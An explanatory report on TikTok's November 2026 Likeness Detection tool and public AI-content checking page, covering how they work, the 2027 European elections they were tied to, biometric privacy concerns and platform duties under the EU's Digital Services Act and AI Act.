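# TikTok's November 2026 deepfake detection launch and Europe's 2027 elections

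## What TikTok launched and which elections come in 2027

In November 2026 TikTok, a short-video platform owned by the Chinese technology company ByteDance, began rolling out a tool called Likeness Detection worldwide. The tool alerts politicians and other prominent people when videos on the platform appear to use AI to imitate them. TikTok presented it at a safety event in London and linked the launch to the national elections due across Europe in 2027. The AFP news agency report *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) named Italy, France and Greece among the countries about to vote.

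A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person or event. AFP's definition also includes text, which makes it wider than the usual meaning and the definition in EU law, which covers only images, video and sound.

A person's likeness is what makes them recognisable, mainly their face and voice. TikTok's likeness detection searches the platform for content that appears to be AI-generated and shows the face of someone who has enrolled. Libertad Digital's *TikTok lanza una herramienta abierta para detectar contenidos creados con inteligencia artificial* (2026) says the tool will also look for misuse of the voice. AFP mentions only the person's image, so the claim about voices is best treated as unconfirmed.

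An AI-generated content label, by contrast, is a notice on a post that AI made or substantially altered it. The person who posts the video can add the label, and AFP reports that TikTok has required this for several years for realistic AI-made images, sound and video. TikTok can also add the label itself, and its *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) promised better technology for doing so. The label doesn't show whether the person on screen agreed to appear, and a correctly labelled video of a prime minister announcing a fictitious tax is still a deepfake. Likeness detection is meant to address this by showing the video to the person it imitates.

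### The London forum

Press reports disagree about the dates. AFP wrote that TikTok announced the launch on Friday 20 November, and that the company's election official had spoken in London the day before. Deutsche Welle's *TikTok lanza herramientas contra desinformación con IA antes de elecciones europeas* (2026) puts both the launch and the forum on Friday. *Tiktok führt Werkzeug zum Erkennen von KI-Desinformation ein* (2026), from the Austrian news agency APA, also dates the announcement to Friday.

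The event almost certainly took place on Thursday 19 November. נהרי (2026), reporting from London for the Israeli site mako in *לא מה שחשבתם*, wrote that TikTok had shown the tools "yesterday (Thursday)". That article went online at 5:35 on Friday morning, London time, and Libertad Digital's account of the forum followed within the hour, so neither can describe an event held later that day. IT之家, a Chinese technology site that drew on TikTok's press release, dates the announcement itself to 19 November in *TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026). TikTok therefore seems to have presented the tool on Thursday, but most readers got the news from the agencies on Friday 20 November, the date usually given for the launch.

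The event was the third of TikTok's safety and innovation forums, and it covered topics besides elections. TikTok announced new parental controls that will let parents see which accounts their children follow, block and exchange messages with, but not read the messages. It also described alerts for parents whose children repeatedly search for material on suicide or self-harm, and released a report on the habits of young users.

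Deutsche Welle reports that an investigation by the Spanish foundation Maldita.es, which had found more than a thousand videos of child sexual abuse circulating on TikTok, was also prominent at the forum. Nine days before the forum, according to a Libertad Digital headline, the Spanish politician Sira Rego had asked the country's data protection authority to suspend the platform. Libertad Digital interprets the package of safeguards as partly a response to pressure from regulators and the public after moderation failures.

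Francesca Scapolo, who leads TikTok's government relations for European elections, linked the tool to voting. Scapolo called protecting the integrity of elections "one of the most critical responsibilities that we have", and said the tool would help politicians and governments find content that might be AI-generated and that others might have shared without their consent. Tom Varghese, whom the industry group C2PA describes as AI lead on TikTok's global public policy team, told the forum that TikTok would remove harmful, misleading or non-consensual depictions of people that break its rules. Valiant Richey is TikTok's global director for partnerships, elections and market integrity, but Deutsche Welle quotes Richey on child abuse material.

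Scapolo's quoted words are about elections in general, and the list of countries appears only in the agencies' own prose. AFP attributes to TikTok the view that the tool is a key part of protecting the 2027 votes "including in Italy, France and Greece", while APA gives the same three countries as background. The three agency accounts share so much wording that they should count as roughly one source for the link between the tool and the 2027 elections. AFP also discloses that TikTok pays it to check videos in several countries.

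Other reports of the same announcement hardly present it as an election story. IT之家's summary of the press release describes a tool that helps eligible creators find and flag unauthorised uses of their likeness, and doesn't mention any vote. The trade journalist Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*, introduces it as a feature "to protect creator IP", meaning the intellectual property of people who make videos for a living. TikTok's tool was therefore described in at least two ways, and the election description reached the public mainly through Scapolo's remarks and the agencies that reported them.

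נהרי reports that the deepfake detection tool is open to creators who meet TikTok's conditions and to the accounts of politicians, parties and government bodies. AFP adds accounts with large followings. Enrolment is voluntary and requires proof of identity. The rollout is gradual, and neither AFP nor APA says when politicians in any particular country will have access.

### The public checking page

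Alongside Likeness Detection, TikTok opened a web page where anyone, with or without an account, can upload a file to check whether TikTok's own AI tools produced it. Some headlines conflated the two, but the page examines only the uploaded file, while Likeness Detection searches the platform on behalf of people who have enrolled.

*TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the page accepts common formats such as MP4, PNG and JPEG, up to 100 megabytes for video or sound and 20 for images. TikTok promises to delete each file after the check and not to train AI on it. The software looks for two kinds of trace. One is an invisible watermark, a signal in the file that software can read but people don't notice. TikTok designed its own version, VeraDura, to survive downloading, editing and reposting. The other is Content Credentials, signed data attached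 to a file that follows C2PA's standard and records how the file was made.

Kitson reports TikTok's warning that the page recognises only content from ByteDance's apps, including the video editor CapCut and the image generator Dreamina. This severely limits its usefulness against election deepfakes, because a fake video of a candidate made with another company's generator will have no VeraDura watermark. A negative result therefore means only that the page found no sign of ByteDance's tools, not that the video is genuine.

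Press reports disagree about one of the figures TikTok published with the launch. IT之家 and נהרי report that TikTok has labelled more than 5 billion AI-generated videos, while Deutsche Welle and Libertad Digital report that users made 5 billion videos with TikTok's own AI tools. The first version is more likely, because IT之家 cites the press release for it. In Europe, TikTok labelled 220 million AI-generated videos between January and September 2026, according to נהרי.

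The company also says that it removes nearly all AI content that breaks its rules before any user reports it. נהרי puts the share at more than 98%, and IT之家 puts it at more than 99%. Both figures can include only violations that TikTok or its users have noticed, so a deepfake that nobody catches does not lower the percentage. This limitation matters more than the difference between the two figures.

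### Which elections

The 2027 elections that TikTok is preparing for are separate national elections, each held under its own country's law. Voters last elected the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected assembly, in June 2024 for a five-year term, and will next do so in 2029. Deutsche Welle's Spanish headline may confuse readers because it uses the phrase "elecciones europeas", and in much of Europe "the European elections" usually means the vote for the European Parliament.

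The dates below are based on each country's constitution or electoral law and the date of its last election. Some are fixed, while others are the latest the law allows, and those elections may be held months earlier.

| Country | What voters choose | When in 2027 | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Parliament | 7 March | Fixed: first Sunday in March, every fourth year |
| France | President | First round on 11 or 18 April, any run-off two weeks later | The constitution leaves only these two Sundays |
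| Finland | Parliament | 18 April | Fixed: third Sunday in April |
| Spain | Local councils and several regional parliaments | 23 May | Fixed: fourth Sunday in May |
| Greece | Parliament | By late July | Latest possible date |
| Poland | Both houses of parliament | Mid-October to mid-November | Window set by the constitution |
| Italy | Both houses of parliament | By late December | Latest possible date |

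The first round of France's presidential election must fall between 20 and 35 days before the sitting president's term ends, and Emmanuel Macron's ends on 13 May 2027. Italy's parliament first met in October 2022 for a five-year term, and the constitution allows up to 70 days after the term ends to hold the election, so the deadline is in late December 2027. Few people expect governments to wait until the last legal day, and a Greek or Italian prime minister can press for an earlier vote if it seems advantageous.

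Spain now has only local and regional elections due in 2027. Its last general election was in July 2023, so the next would ordinarily have come in 2027. But on 5 October 2026, after parliament rejected two government decrees on housing, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an early election for 29 November, as Xinhua's *Spanish PM calls early general election in November* (2026) and Reuters' *Spanish PM Sanchez calls snap election* (2026) reported.

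TikTok held its forum ten days before a general election in one of the EU's largest countries, yet AFP's report of the launch skips that election and focuses on the following year. The simplest explanation is that the tool could have done little for a campaign so close to its end, because it is still arriving in stages and each politician has to enrol. Time is also short before the first votes of 2027. Estonia votes 15 weeks after the launch, and the earliest possible French date is about five weeks after that. For candidates in either country, the date TikTok opens enrolment there matters more than the date of the announcement. Italian and Greek candidates probably have longer, but they cannot be sure.

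### Why the link needs explaining

Two EU laws form the background to the launch. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, and the strictest apply to the largest platforms. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and its transparency rules require providers to mark AI-made content and users of AI to disclose deepfakes. The Act has been law since August 2024, but its transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, less than four months before TikTok's forum. Kitson's statement that the Act "came into force on 2 August" is therefore slightly imprecise.

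TikTok presented the tool's global launch as protection for elections in Europe, but the tool is not specific to Europe or to voting. TikTok began testing it with some creators in the United States, according to Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube’s Playbook on Deepfakes*.

TikTok says the tool protects elections. Candidates are obvious targets for deepfakes, and a convincing one can spread widely before a campaign team hears of it. A platform that searches for the candidate's face could help the team find out sooner.

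A second explanation is legal. The DSA requires TikTok to assess and reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate and fine it if it falls short. TikTok therefore has good reason to show regulators well before voting starts that it is preparing.

The third is commercial. YouTube already had a likeness detection tool, and TikTok said in 2025 that better technology would let it cut moderation jobs around the world. On this view, TikTok needed the product anyway to keep its creators and hold down the cost of human review, and the elections let it present the launch as a public service.

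## TikTok's case: how the tool works and what it is for

Without Likeness Detection, a campaign usually depends on a supporter or journalist to spot a suspected fake and tell the campaign, which then has to find the post and report it. TikTok argues that software can remove most of these steps. In remarks quoted by AFP, Scapolo said "potentially" twice, once about whether AI made a video and once about whether the politician had consented to it. That caution was right, because the software can only flag suspect videos, and a person still has to judge each one.

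Politicians are well placed to judge whether a video of them is real. If a video shows a party leader withdrawing from the race, the leader knows immediately whether it happened. A moderator can't tell from the picture, and a fact-checker may need hours to trace the footage and get an answer from the party. This is the best reason for alerting the person on screen instead of leaving everything to moderators, though none of TikTok's speakers is on record making the argument in full. An early alert also has some value whatever TikTok decides, because the campaign can publish a denial while the video is still up.

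The platform's size strengthens the argument, because no campaign team can search that many videos by hand. TikTok's *New ways we're leveraging technology to keep our community safe* (2025) reported more than 100 million uploads a day and more than 200 million users in Europe.

TikTok also has to act on what the politician finds, as Varghese promised. Deutsche Welle presents the new tools as an answer to posts that slip past the existing AI labels. Richey made a similar point about child abuse material, saying that TikTok bans it completely but has to keep closing gaps because criminals find ways round the ban. The same reasoning applies to deepfakes, since a rule against deceptive videos does little if TikTok can't find them.

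Relying on the politician is risky because they may have a strong motive to call a genuine but embarrassing video fake. TikTok limits the damage by letting the politician report a video but not take it down.

### From enrolment to TikTok's decision

Large accounts can enrol, but Deutsche Welle doesn't say how many followers they need. It is also unclear how a party would use the tool, since a party has no face. Presumably each of its politicians would have to enrol separately. The tool also appears to require a TikTok account. If so, candidates who aren't on the platform can't use it, even though other people can still post fakes of them there.

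A politician who opts in has to prove their identity to an outside company. This protects both TikTok and other people from impostors. Without the check, someone could sign up as the French president, receive a list of videos that show the president's face and report the satirical ones.

TikTok then looks for the face, presumably in the way face recognition software generally does. Such software turns a face into a template, which is a list of numbers that describes it, and measures how close that template is to those of the faces in a video. If two templates are closer than some threshold, the software reports a match. A loose threshold produces many false alerts, while a strict one misses fakes in which the face is small, blurred or badly made.

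When TikTok tested the tool with US creators in July 2026, it told them on the sign-up screens that it would search AI-generated content for their likeness, according to Net Influencer. This limit is sensible because a prime minister would otherwise get an alert for every news clip they appeared in, and it also reduces false matches. TikTok announced in July that over 3 billion videos had been labelled as AI-generated (ChannelX, 2026), and by November the figure was over 5 billion. That is an increase of very roughly 15 million a day, although some of the labels may have been added to older videos.

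If the software wrongly matched a given politician's face in one of every million videos, searching 15 million videos a day would produce about 15 false alerts a day for that politician. Searching all of TikTok's uploads would produce 100 or more. With one error in every 100 million videos, searching 15 million a day would produce about one false alert a week. These error rates are only illustrations, but they show why even very accurate software needs a person to review the results.

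TikTok has to recognise a video as AI-made before it looks for the politician's face, so a deepfake that passes for genuine footage may never trigger an alert.

When the software finds a possible match, it notifies the politician. Deutsche Welle reports that the notifications cover accounts as well as individual posts, so the tool should also help with fake profiles. The politician reviews the material and can report it directly to TikTok's safety teams, who decide what to do about it.

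That decision depends on TikTok's Community Guidelines, the rules for everything people post there, which treat politicians differently from private citizens. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, an undated policy statement, bans AI content that uses a private adult's likeness without permission. For public figures, it bans a narrower range of AI content, including content that impersonates them or falsely shows them giving or receiving an endorsement or being bullied. It also bans AI content that could mislead viewers about real events.

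So a politician's lack of consent may not be enough for removal. A correctly labeled AI-made clip of a finance minister singing opera probably stays within the written rules even if the minister objects, while a clip of the same minister endorsing a rival party breaks them. Politicians will want to report clips that depict them "without their consent," in Scapolo's phrase, but TikTok does not have to remove all of them. Varghese did say TikTok would remove non-consensual depictions, and if the company applies that standard to politicians, it will be stricter than its policy page. The narrower rule seems preferable, since letting politicians veto every AI-made image of themselves would allow them to block a lot of satire.

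The person who posted the video also has some protection. TikTok's US joint venture wrote in an April 2026 filing, published by California's attorney general, that it tells people when it removes their content, explains why and lets them appeal. People who report a post can follow the outcome in the app. The filing covers the US service, but the DSA gives users in Europe similar rights.

Neither AFP nor Deutsche Welle mentions a deadline for TikTok to decide on a report. The tool can shorten the time between upload and report, but a candidate benefits much less than the launch suggested if the report then waits two days for a moderator.

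### What the US test can tell European politicians

The July test is the best guide to how enrolment works, but TikTok has confirmed only some of the test's details for the worldwide version. Net Influencer describes the test, and Deutsche Welle gives the fullest account of the November launch.

| Detail | US test, July 2026 | Worldwide version, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enrol | Some US creators | Verified creators, politicians, other public figures and accounts with many followers |
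| Identity check | By the verification company Jumio, with a live selfie scan and an ID document | By an outside company; name and method unconfirmed |
| What TikTok searches | New uploads that contain AI-generated content | AI-generated content on the platform; unclear whether this includes older videos |
| What the person can do | Review and report posts and accounts | The same |
| Voices | No mention | Unconfirmed |
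| ID and face data | TikTok keeps no ID documents and uses face data only to find the person's likeness | Unconfirmed |

If the worldwide version also searches only new uploads, a politician who enrols after a fake has appeared will get no alert about it, although copies posted later might still trigger one. Candidates should therefore enrol before the campaign starts. If the check requires a live selfie, each candidate has to do it in person, so a party's press office can't enrol all its candidates for them.

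Libertad Digital's unconfirmed claim that the tool covers voices looks doubtful. Participants in the US test submitted a selfie and an identity document but, as far as Net Influencer reports, no voice recording. TikTok could in principle take a voice sample from a politician's own videos. Until it says it does, politicians should assume that the tool detects only faces and will miss a cloned voice played over a still picture of a polling station.

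Chen (2026) states in *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* that TikTok has published no accuracy figures for either of its new tools. Chen writes for a small AI news site, a weak authority for such a claim, but AFP, Deutsche Welle and Kitson don't give any figures either. Judging Likeness Detection would require at least two numbers: the share of deepfakes of enrolled people that it finds, and the share of its alerts that are correct. The removal rate of over 99% that TikTok published with the launch doesn't measure either of these.

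### How the checking page reads a file

Deutsche Welle says a typical user of the public checking page downloads a suspicious video from TikTok, uploads it and gets an answer within seconds. According to Kitson, the ByteDance apps that the page recognises include Hypic and Pippit as well as CapCut and Dreamina.

Content Credentials, one of the two traces the page looks for, are metadata, meaning information stored alongside the picture. Their digital signature lets software detect whether someone has altered them. But they are easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy them and many websites and editing programs discard them when they process a file.

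TikTok added the invisible watermark to deal with this problem. In a July 2026 conference talk, *Robust AIGC Provenance with Invisible Watermarking*, Wu said that TikTok joined C2PA in 2024 and labelled AI content with records that anyone could verify, then built a watermark that would be harder to lose. Software embeds this kind of watermark in the picture itself by making many changes to the pixels that are too faint for people to see. A detector that knows the pattern can still find it after compression or cropping has destroyed some of it. TikTok (2025) announced that only TikTok could read its watermark, which makes it harder for others to remove because they can't easily check whether they have succeeded.

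Secret watermarks also help explain why the page recognises only content from ByteDance's apps. If another company's video generator adds its own secret watermark, TikTok can't read it.

The limitation is harder to explain for Content Credentials, because C2PA's standard is open. TikTok already reads credentials from some other companies' tools when people upload videos, and uses them to add labels. Its policy statement also points users to C2PA's public Verify tool, which can read them. TikTok could therefore have let the checking page report credentials from other companies too, so restricting it to ByteDance's apps looks deliberate. TikTok may have wanted to keep the results simple. Even a broader page would have missed a lot. Fortune (2024) reported that when TikTok adopted the standard, both TikTok and the software company Adobe warned that Content Credentials would not identify all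 AI-generated content on the platform.

A positive result is useful to a candidate because it is good evidence that someone used ByteDance's AI tools on the video, but it doesn't prove that the video is deceptive. Hutchinson quotes TikTok's explanation that the page covers content "generated or edited" with its AI features, so a real speech with an AI-made background might also produce a positive result.

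### What TikTok already does at elections

TikTok's new tool is a way to find violations of existing rules, and it adds no new ones. TikTok had already banned harmfully misleading AI content "whether it's labeled or not" (TikTok, 2024), and in 2024 it signed an industry agreement against the deceptive use of AI in elections. It also had a labelling rule in place, and it automatically labels content made with its own AI effects.

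The parliamentary elections in Moldova and the Czech Republic in the autumn of 2025 show how TikTok usually prepares for a vote. TikTok (2025) announced its plans for Moldova on 21 August, a little over five weeks before polling day. It set up a team of specialists in cybersecurity, misinformation and election integrity, opened an election centre in the app with the country's electoral commission, and used Reuters as a fact-checker. TikTok also said that in 2025 it had removed three networks, totalling more than 400 accounts, that targeted Moldovan and other European audiences with political content about Moldova.

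TikTok prepared similarly for the Czech election. It opened the election centre on 4 September, a month before the vote, and sent users there through search prompts and tags on videos (TikTok, 2025). The American organisation Lead Stories was its fact-checking partner. TikTok gave the Czech telecommunications regulator and other authorities dedicated channels for reporting content, and it took part in a rapid response system under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. It also restated its ban on misleading AI content about public figures.

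These measures have limits. The election centre for Moldova's 2024 presidential election and referendum received around 85,000 visits, and roughly 1.5 million people voted in the first round. Even if every visit came from a different voter, the centre reached only about one voter in 18. A video gets an AI label only if the person who posts it discloses the AI or TikTok detects it. Fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people upload.

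Neither announcement describes a service that searched for fakes of candidates and told them the results, a gap that the new tool could fill. The election centres and labels are for voters, and the dedicated reporting channels are for authorities. A Czech or Moldovan candidate could report a fake like any other user. YouTube had by then started to build such a service, and later opened it to a pilot group that included political candidates, according to its announcement *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*.

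Likeness Detection covers only real people who have enrolled, and much political AI content doesn't show a specific real person. A video of an invented pensioner complaining about a government, for example, would fall under a separate TikTok project. Biometric Update's *TikTok’s AI message blurs the line between creativity and security* reports that in July 2026 the company promised to test better detection of accounts that mass-produce AI videos on subjects such as politics, finance and health.

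### Handing face data to a company owned by ByteDance

Politicians have to give biometric data to a Chinese-owned company to get this protection, which some will find unacceptable. The European Commission and the European Parliament barred TikTok from their staff's work devices in 2023 over security concerns, and a minister who can't have the app on an official phone may be reluctant to let it scan their face.

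TikTok's answer so far comes from the US test. Its US spokesperson, Zachary Kizer, said that TikTok "does not retain ID documents" and uses facial information only to match the person's likeness and help find unauthorised uses, according to Net Influencer. The statement does not cover how long TikTok keeps the face template. TikTok presumably has to keep it for as long as the search continues, but a politician would want to know how soon TikTok deletes it after they stop using the tool. Kizer was also speaking about the United States, where a separate joint venture has been responsible for protecting users' data since January 2026. TikTok has not confirmed that the same terms apply in Europe.

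Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process biometric data to identify someone unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. An ordinary photograph doesn't count as biometric data, but a template that software makes from it to identify the person does. In its notice for the US test, TikTok warned that the face data might be biometric data under the applicable law.

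The natural exception for a voluntary tool is explicit consent. The politician must know what they are agreeing to and can withdraw consent at any time, after which TikTok would normally have to delete the template. The GDPR also restricts TikTok from using the data for purposes incompatible with the original one, so secretly adding a candidate's template to a general face recognition system, for example, would be illegal.

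A politician can consent to having their face analysed, but the software may also have to analyse the faces of other people who haven't consented. Searching only AI-generated content reduces this problem, but a video with one faked face can still show real bystanders. It is unclear how a data protection authority would treat those brief comparisons.

Written rules also matter less if the company doesn't follow them, and TikTok has a poor record here. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, fined it €530 million. Staff in China had been able to access European users' data remotely, and the regulator found that TikTok had failed to verify and demonstrate that the data received protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. It ordered TikTok to fix this within six months or suspend the transfers. TikTok had said during the inquiry that it didn't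 store European users' data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it told the regulator it had discovered a limited amount there. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July.

TikTok said it would appeal. It argued that the decision covered a period before Project Clover, its programme for storing European data in Europe and restricting access to it. It also said it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data, or given them any. The decision gives politicians good reason to ask for more than an assurance. But it doesn't show that anyone in China can see the new tool's face templates, because it concerned user data in general and came more than a year before the worldwide launch.

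How much the objection should count depends on who is enrolling. A national politician's face is already public, and a foreign intelligence service could make a template from campaign photographs without TikTok's help. The identity document is more sensitive, and so is the record of which videos the politician reviewed and reported, which might show what worries a campaign. For an ordinary parliamentary candidate, these risks seem small next to the harm of a convincing fake in the last week before a vote, though a defence minister could reasonably decide otherwise. TikTok could make the choice easier by publishing, for Europe specifically, where it stores the templates, which staff can access them and when it deletes them.

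## What EU law asks of platforms about deepfakes and elections

TikTok has legal reasons to act on election deepfakes in Europe. The DSA governs TikTok as a video platform. The AI Act mostly governs companies that offer AI generators and people who use them professionally, and it applies to TikTok mainly because TikTok and ByteDance offer such generators. Of the two tools from the London forum, the public checking page comes close to something the AI Act requires, but neither law mentions anything like Likeness Detection.

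### The DSA's duty to find and reduce risks

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms to look for systemic risks, which are harms to society that stem from a service's design, operation or use. These include damage to public debate and elections. Very large platforms are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and TikTok is well over that threshold. A platform must assess the risks at least once a year, and also before it adds a function that is likely to have a critical impact on them. Adding an AI video generator to TikTok a month before a presidential election would probably require an assessment, but adding a tool that alerts politicians probably wouldn't.

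Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. It lists eleven kinds of measure that a platform may use. The last, point (k), is to mark deepfakes prominently and give users an easy way to indicate that a post is one, according to Prighter's reprint of this part of the law, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes* calls this a "transparency-first" approach, in which the main remedy for a deceptive but lawful deepfake is a label rather than removal. Platforms can set stricter rules, as TikTok does by banning misleading AI content even when it is labelled.

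Likeness Detection does neither of the things in point (k), so it fits better under point (a), which covers changes to a platform's features, or point (c), which covers changes to its moderation, including how fast and how well it handles reports of illegal content. TikTok can therefore count the tool as a way of reducing a risk, but it could have chosen a different way.

The DSA also forbids authorities to impose a general obligation on platforms to monitor what users post (Article 8), but it lets platforms search voluntarily without losing their legal protection as hosts (Article 7). A duty to compare every upload with every politician's face would probably conflict with Article 8, so the EU is more likely to encourage such tools than to require them.

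An independent auditor paid by the platform checks once a year whether the platform has met its duties. If the auditor finds problems, the platform has a month to set out how it will fix them or explain why it won't. Only the Commission enforces Articles 34 and 35, and it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking them.

The weakness of this system is that it starts with the platform's assessment of itself. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviewed the Romanian, German and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025 and found "a sobering picture" of the law's effectiveness. It argues that the system depends on platforms being open about the risks they find. A company that assesses itself has good reason to adopt measures it can cite, and a named tool with a launch event is easier to cite than a better-staffed moderation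 team.

### What the Commission recommends before a vote

Article 35 gives little detail about elections, so the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) in April 2024, shortly before that year's European Parliament elections. The guidelines also cover national elections, as well as local and regional votes if a platform's own assessment finds a risk. That could include the Spanish local elections of May 2027. The guidelines are recommendations, and a platform may choose other measures that suit its service.

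The guidelines give separate advice to services where people can create AI content and services where people can spread it, and TikTok is both. Under the advice on creation, TikTok should ensure that software can detect what its generators produce, which the Commission considers particularly important for content about candidates, politicians and parties. It should also test its generators for election misuse before releasing them, and block prompts that break its rules on elections.

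The European Commission's guidelines say that TikTok, as a service that spreads AI content, should label deepfakes clearly, give users a simple way to add labels and keep the label on when someone shares the video. It should also look for watermarks and metadata, and reduce the reach of AI-made falsehoods about the voting process. The guidelines also recommend rules against impersonating candidates, a fast response to deepfakes of them, and open communication with campaign organisations during the campaign. Likeness Detection would serve these last three aims, but the guidelines don't recommend searching for a candidate's face and telling the candidate the results.

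The timing of the launch fits the Commission's guidelines fairly well. They advise platforms to have their measures working one to six months or more before an electoral period, depending on the risk, and to keep them running for at least a month after the vote. Counting back from polling day, the six-month point fell on 7 September 2026 for Estonia and on 11 October for the earliest French date. TikTok launched on 20 November, after both of those dates but more than a month before either vote. However, the guidelines call for working measures, so if Estonian candidates can't enrol until late February, TikTok will have missed even the one-month point there. It certainly missed that point for Spain's general election on 29 November.

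The European Commission's guidelines recommend that platforms show their moderation doesn't affect the equality of candidates. That could be hard for TikTok to show if Likeness Detection works only for politicians with TikTok accounts, because it could protect an established party leader better than a newcomer who has never joined. The Commission also recommends performance measures and a review after each election, including how long the platform took to respond to reports. TikTok published no response times with the launch, but it could include them in a review of the French election.

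The guidelines also rely on a voluntary industry code, then called the Code of Practice on Disinformation. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the DSA, and since July 2025 it has been the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Joining is still voluntary, but auditors now check each year whether very large platforms keep the commitments they sign up to, and a platform can cite the code as part of its effort to reduce risks.

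Signatories to the code agree to have policies against manipulative behaviour, including impersonation and malicious deepfakes. Around elections they also run the rapid response system that TikTok used for the Czech vote. Fact-checkers and civil society groups in the system can send urgent cases to a platform, which judges them under its own rules. Candidates can't use this channel themselves, so they have to persuade one of those groups to report a fake. Likeness Detection gives them a more direct way to reach TikTok.

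The newest part of the EU's election policy is the European Democracy Shield, which the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented in November 2025. It is a programme of planned work and adds no legal duties for platforms. The plans include a protocol for handling large information attacks under the DSA, guidance on using AI in elections and an update to the election toolkit that the Commission gave national regulators in February 2025. The Commission also said it would work with the code's signatories on detecting and labelling AI-made content. Regulators are likely to raise these topics with TikTok in meetings before the 2027 votes, and having a new detection tool will probably make those meetings easier for the company.

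### The AI Act and its December deadline

The AI Act's transparency rules, set out in Article 50, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Two of them concern deepfakes. Providers (companies that offer AI generators) must mark their generators' output so that software can recognise it, and must make sure that people can detect it. Deployers (people or organisations that use a generator professionally) must disclose that a deepfake is AI-made.

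Shortly before the rules began to apply, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. It gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Providers of newer generators got no extension, and neither did deployers. Spain voted three days before the December deadline, so throughout its election campaign an older video generator could still lawfully produce a fake of Pedro Sánchez without a watermark.

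TikTok opened its public checking page less than two weeks before this deadline, and the page looks a lot like an attempt to meet it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a watermark alone is not enough. The provider must also give people who may see the content a way to detect it, with a human-readable result. TikTok's page does this for ByteDance's generators. The duty covers only a provider's own output, which explains the page's narrow scope better than a wish to keep it simple does. TikTok's promise to delete uploads also matches the guidelines, which call for deleting personal data after the check.

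TikTok's page may not satisfy the Commission for long. While there is no common standard for watermarks, the guidelines let a provider use its own detector, but only for a limited time and only if it works with other providers' detectors. The Commission ultimately expects a shared detector, ideally one that runs on the user's device. TikTok's page is far from that, because it requires an upload and covers only ByteDance's apps.

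Providers can also follow a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The code's first draft, from December 2025, called for signed metadata, an invisible watermark and a free way to detect them. TikTok's combination of Content Credentials, VeraDura and a public checking page follows the same pattern. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. However, under the European Parliament and Council's amending law, such codes don't create a presumption that a company complies.

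Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The 3% limit applies to ByteDance because its turnover is above €500 million, the point at which 3% exceeds €15 million. The amending law also puts AI systems built into very large platforms under the Commission's AI Office. The Commission will therefore supervise both TikTok's built-in generators under the AI Act and its election risks under the DSA, and it will normally start from the DSA risk assessment.

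### Who owes what when a fake appears

Suppose that in March 2027 a realistic video on TikTok shows a French presidential candidate promising to abolish the state pension. The candidate never said it. A press officer for a rival party made the video with a commercial AI generator and posted it from the party's account.

The company that offers the generator had to put a machine-readable mark in the video and provide a way to detect it. That company may not be the one that built the underlying AI model, because Article 50 applies to finished AI systems and doesn't explicitly cover general-purpose models. If a small firm builds a video app on someone else's model, the small firm must make sure the videos are marked, although it can rely on marking that the model's maker has already built in. The same duty applies to open-source generators. It covers only marking and detection, so the company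 doesn't have to check whether the candidate agreed to the video.

The party is the deployer, since its press officer acted on its instructions. It must label the video as AI-made in a way viewers can see or hear without special software, so the invisible watermark doesn't meet this duty. The same duty would apply if the party had worked from outside the EU and posted the video for French voters, though an authority would find it much harder to enforce.

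TikTok owes nothing under the AI Act if it only hosts the video. The European Commission states that platforms in this role aren't deployers, and merely encourages them to preserve marks and labels and help people detect AI content. TikTok's obligations come from the DSA. It must have reasonable measures against election risks, such as labels on deepfakes, and it must apply its own rules with care. If someone reports the video as illegal, it also has to decide on the report in a timely way and tell that person the result. Some changes to the example would alter these duties:

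| Change to the example | What the person posting owes | What TikTok owes |
|---|---|---|
| A private supporter makes and posts the video | No label under the AI Act, as the Commission reads it; TikTok's own rules still require one | The same |
| The party's video is obvious satire | A disclosure that doesn't spoil the joke | Particular care for free expression before restricting it |
| TikTok's own AI tool made the video | The same | A machine-readable mark and a means of detection, as provider |
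| The video breaks national law, for example on defamation | The label, which doesn't make the video legal | A decision on its legality that ignores whether it has a label |

The AI Act exempts individuals who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity", which could matter a great deal in an election. The European Commission's final guidelines give the example of deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, deepfakes posted publicly would not have been exempt. Under the final version, a retired teacher who makes the pension video alone and posts it to 100,000 followers for no reward would not have to label it under the Act. An influencer who earns money from posting regularly would have to. If a volunteer made the video on the party's behalf, the party would have to label it.

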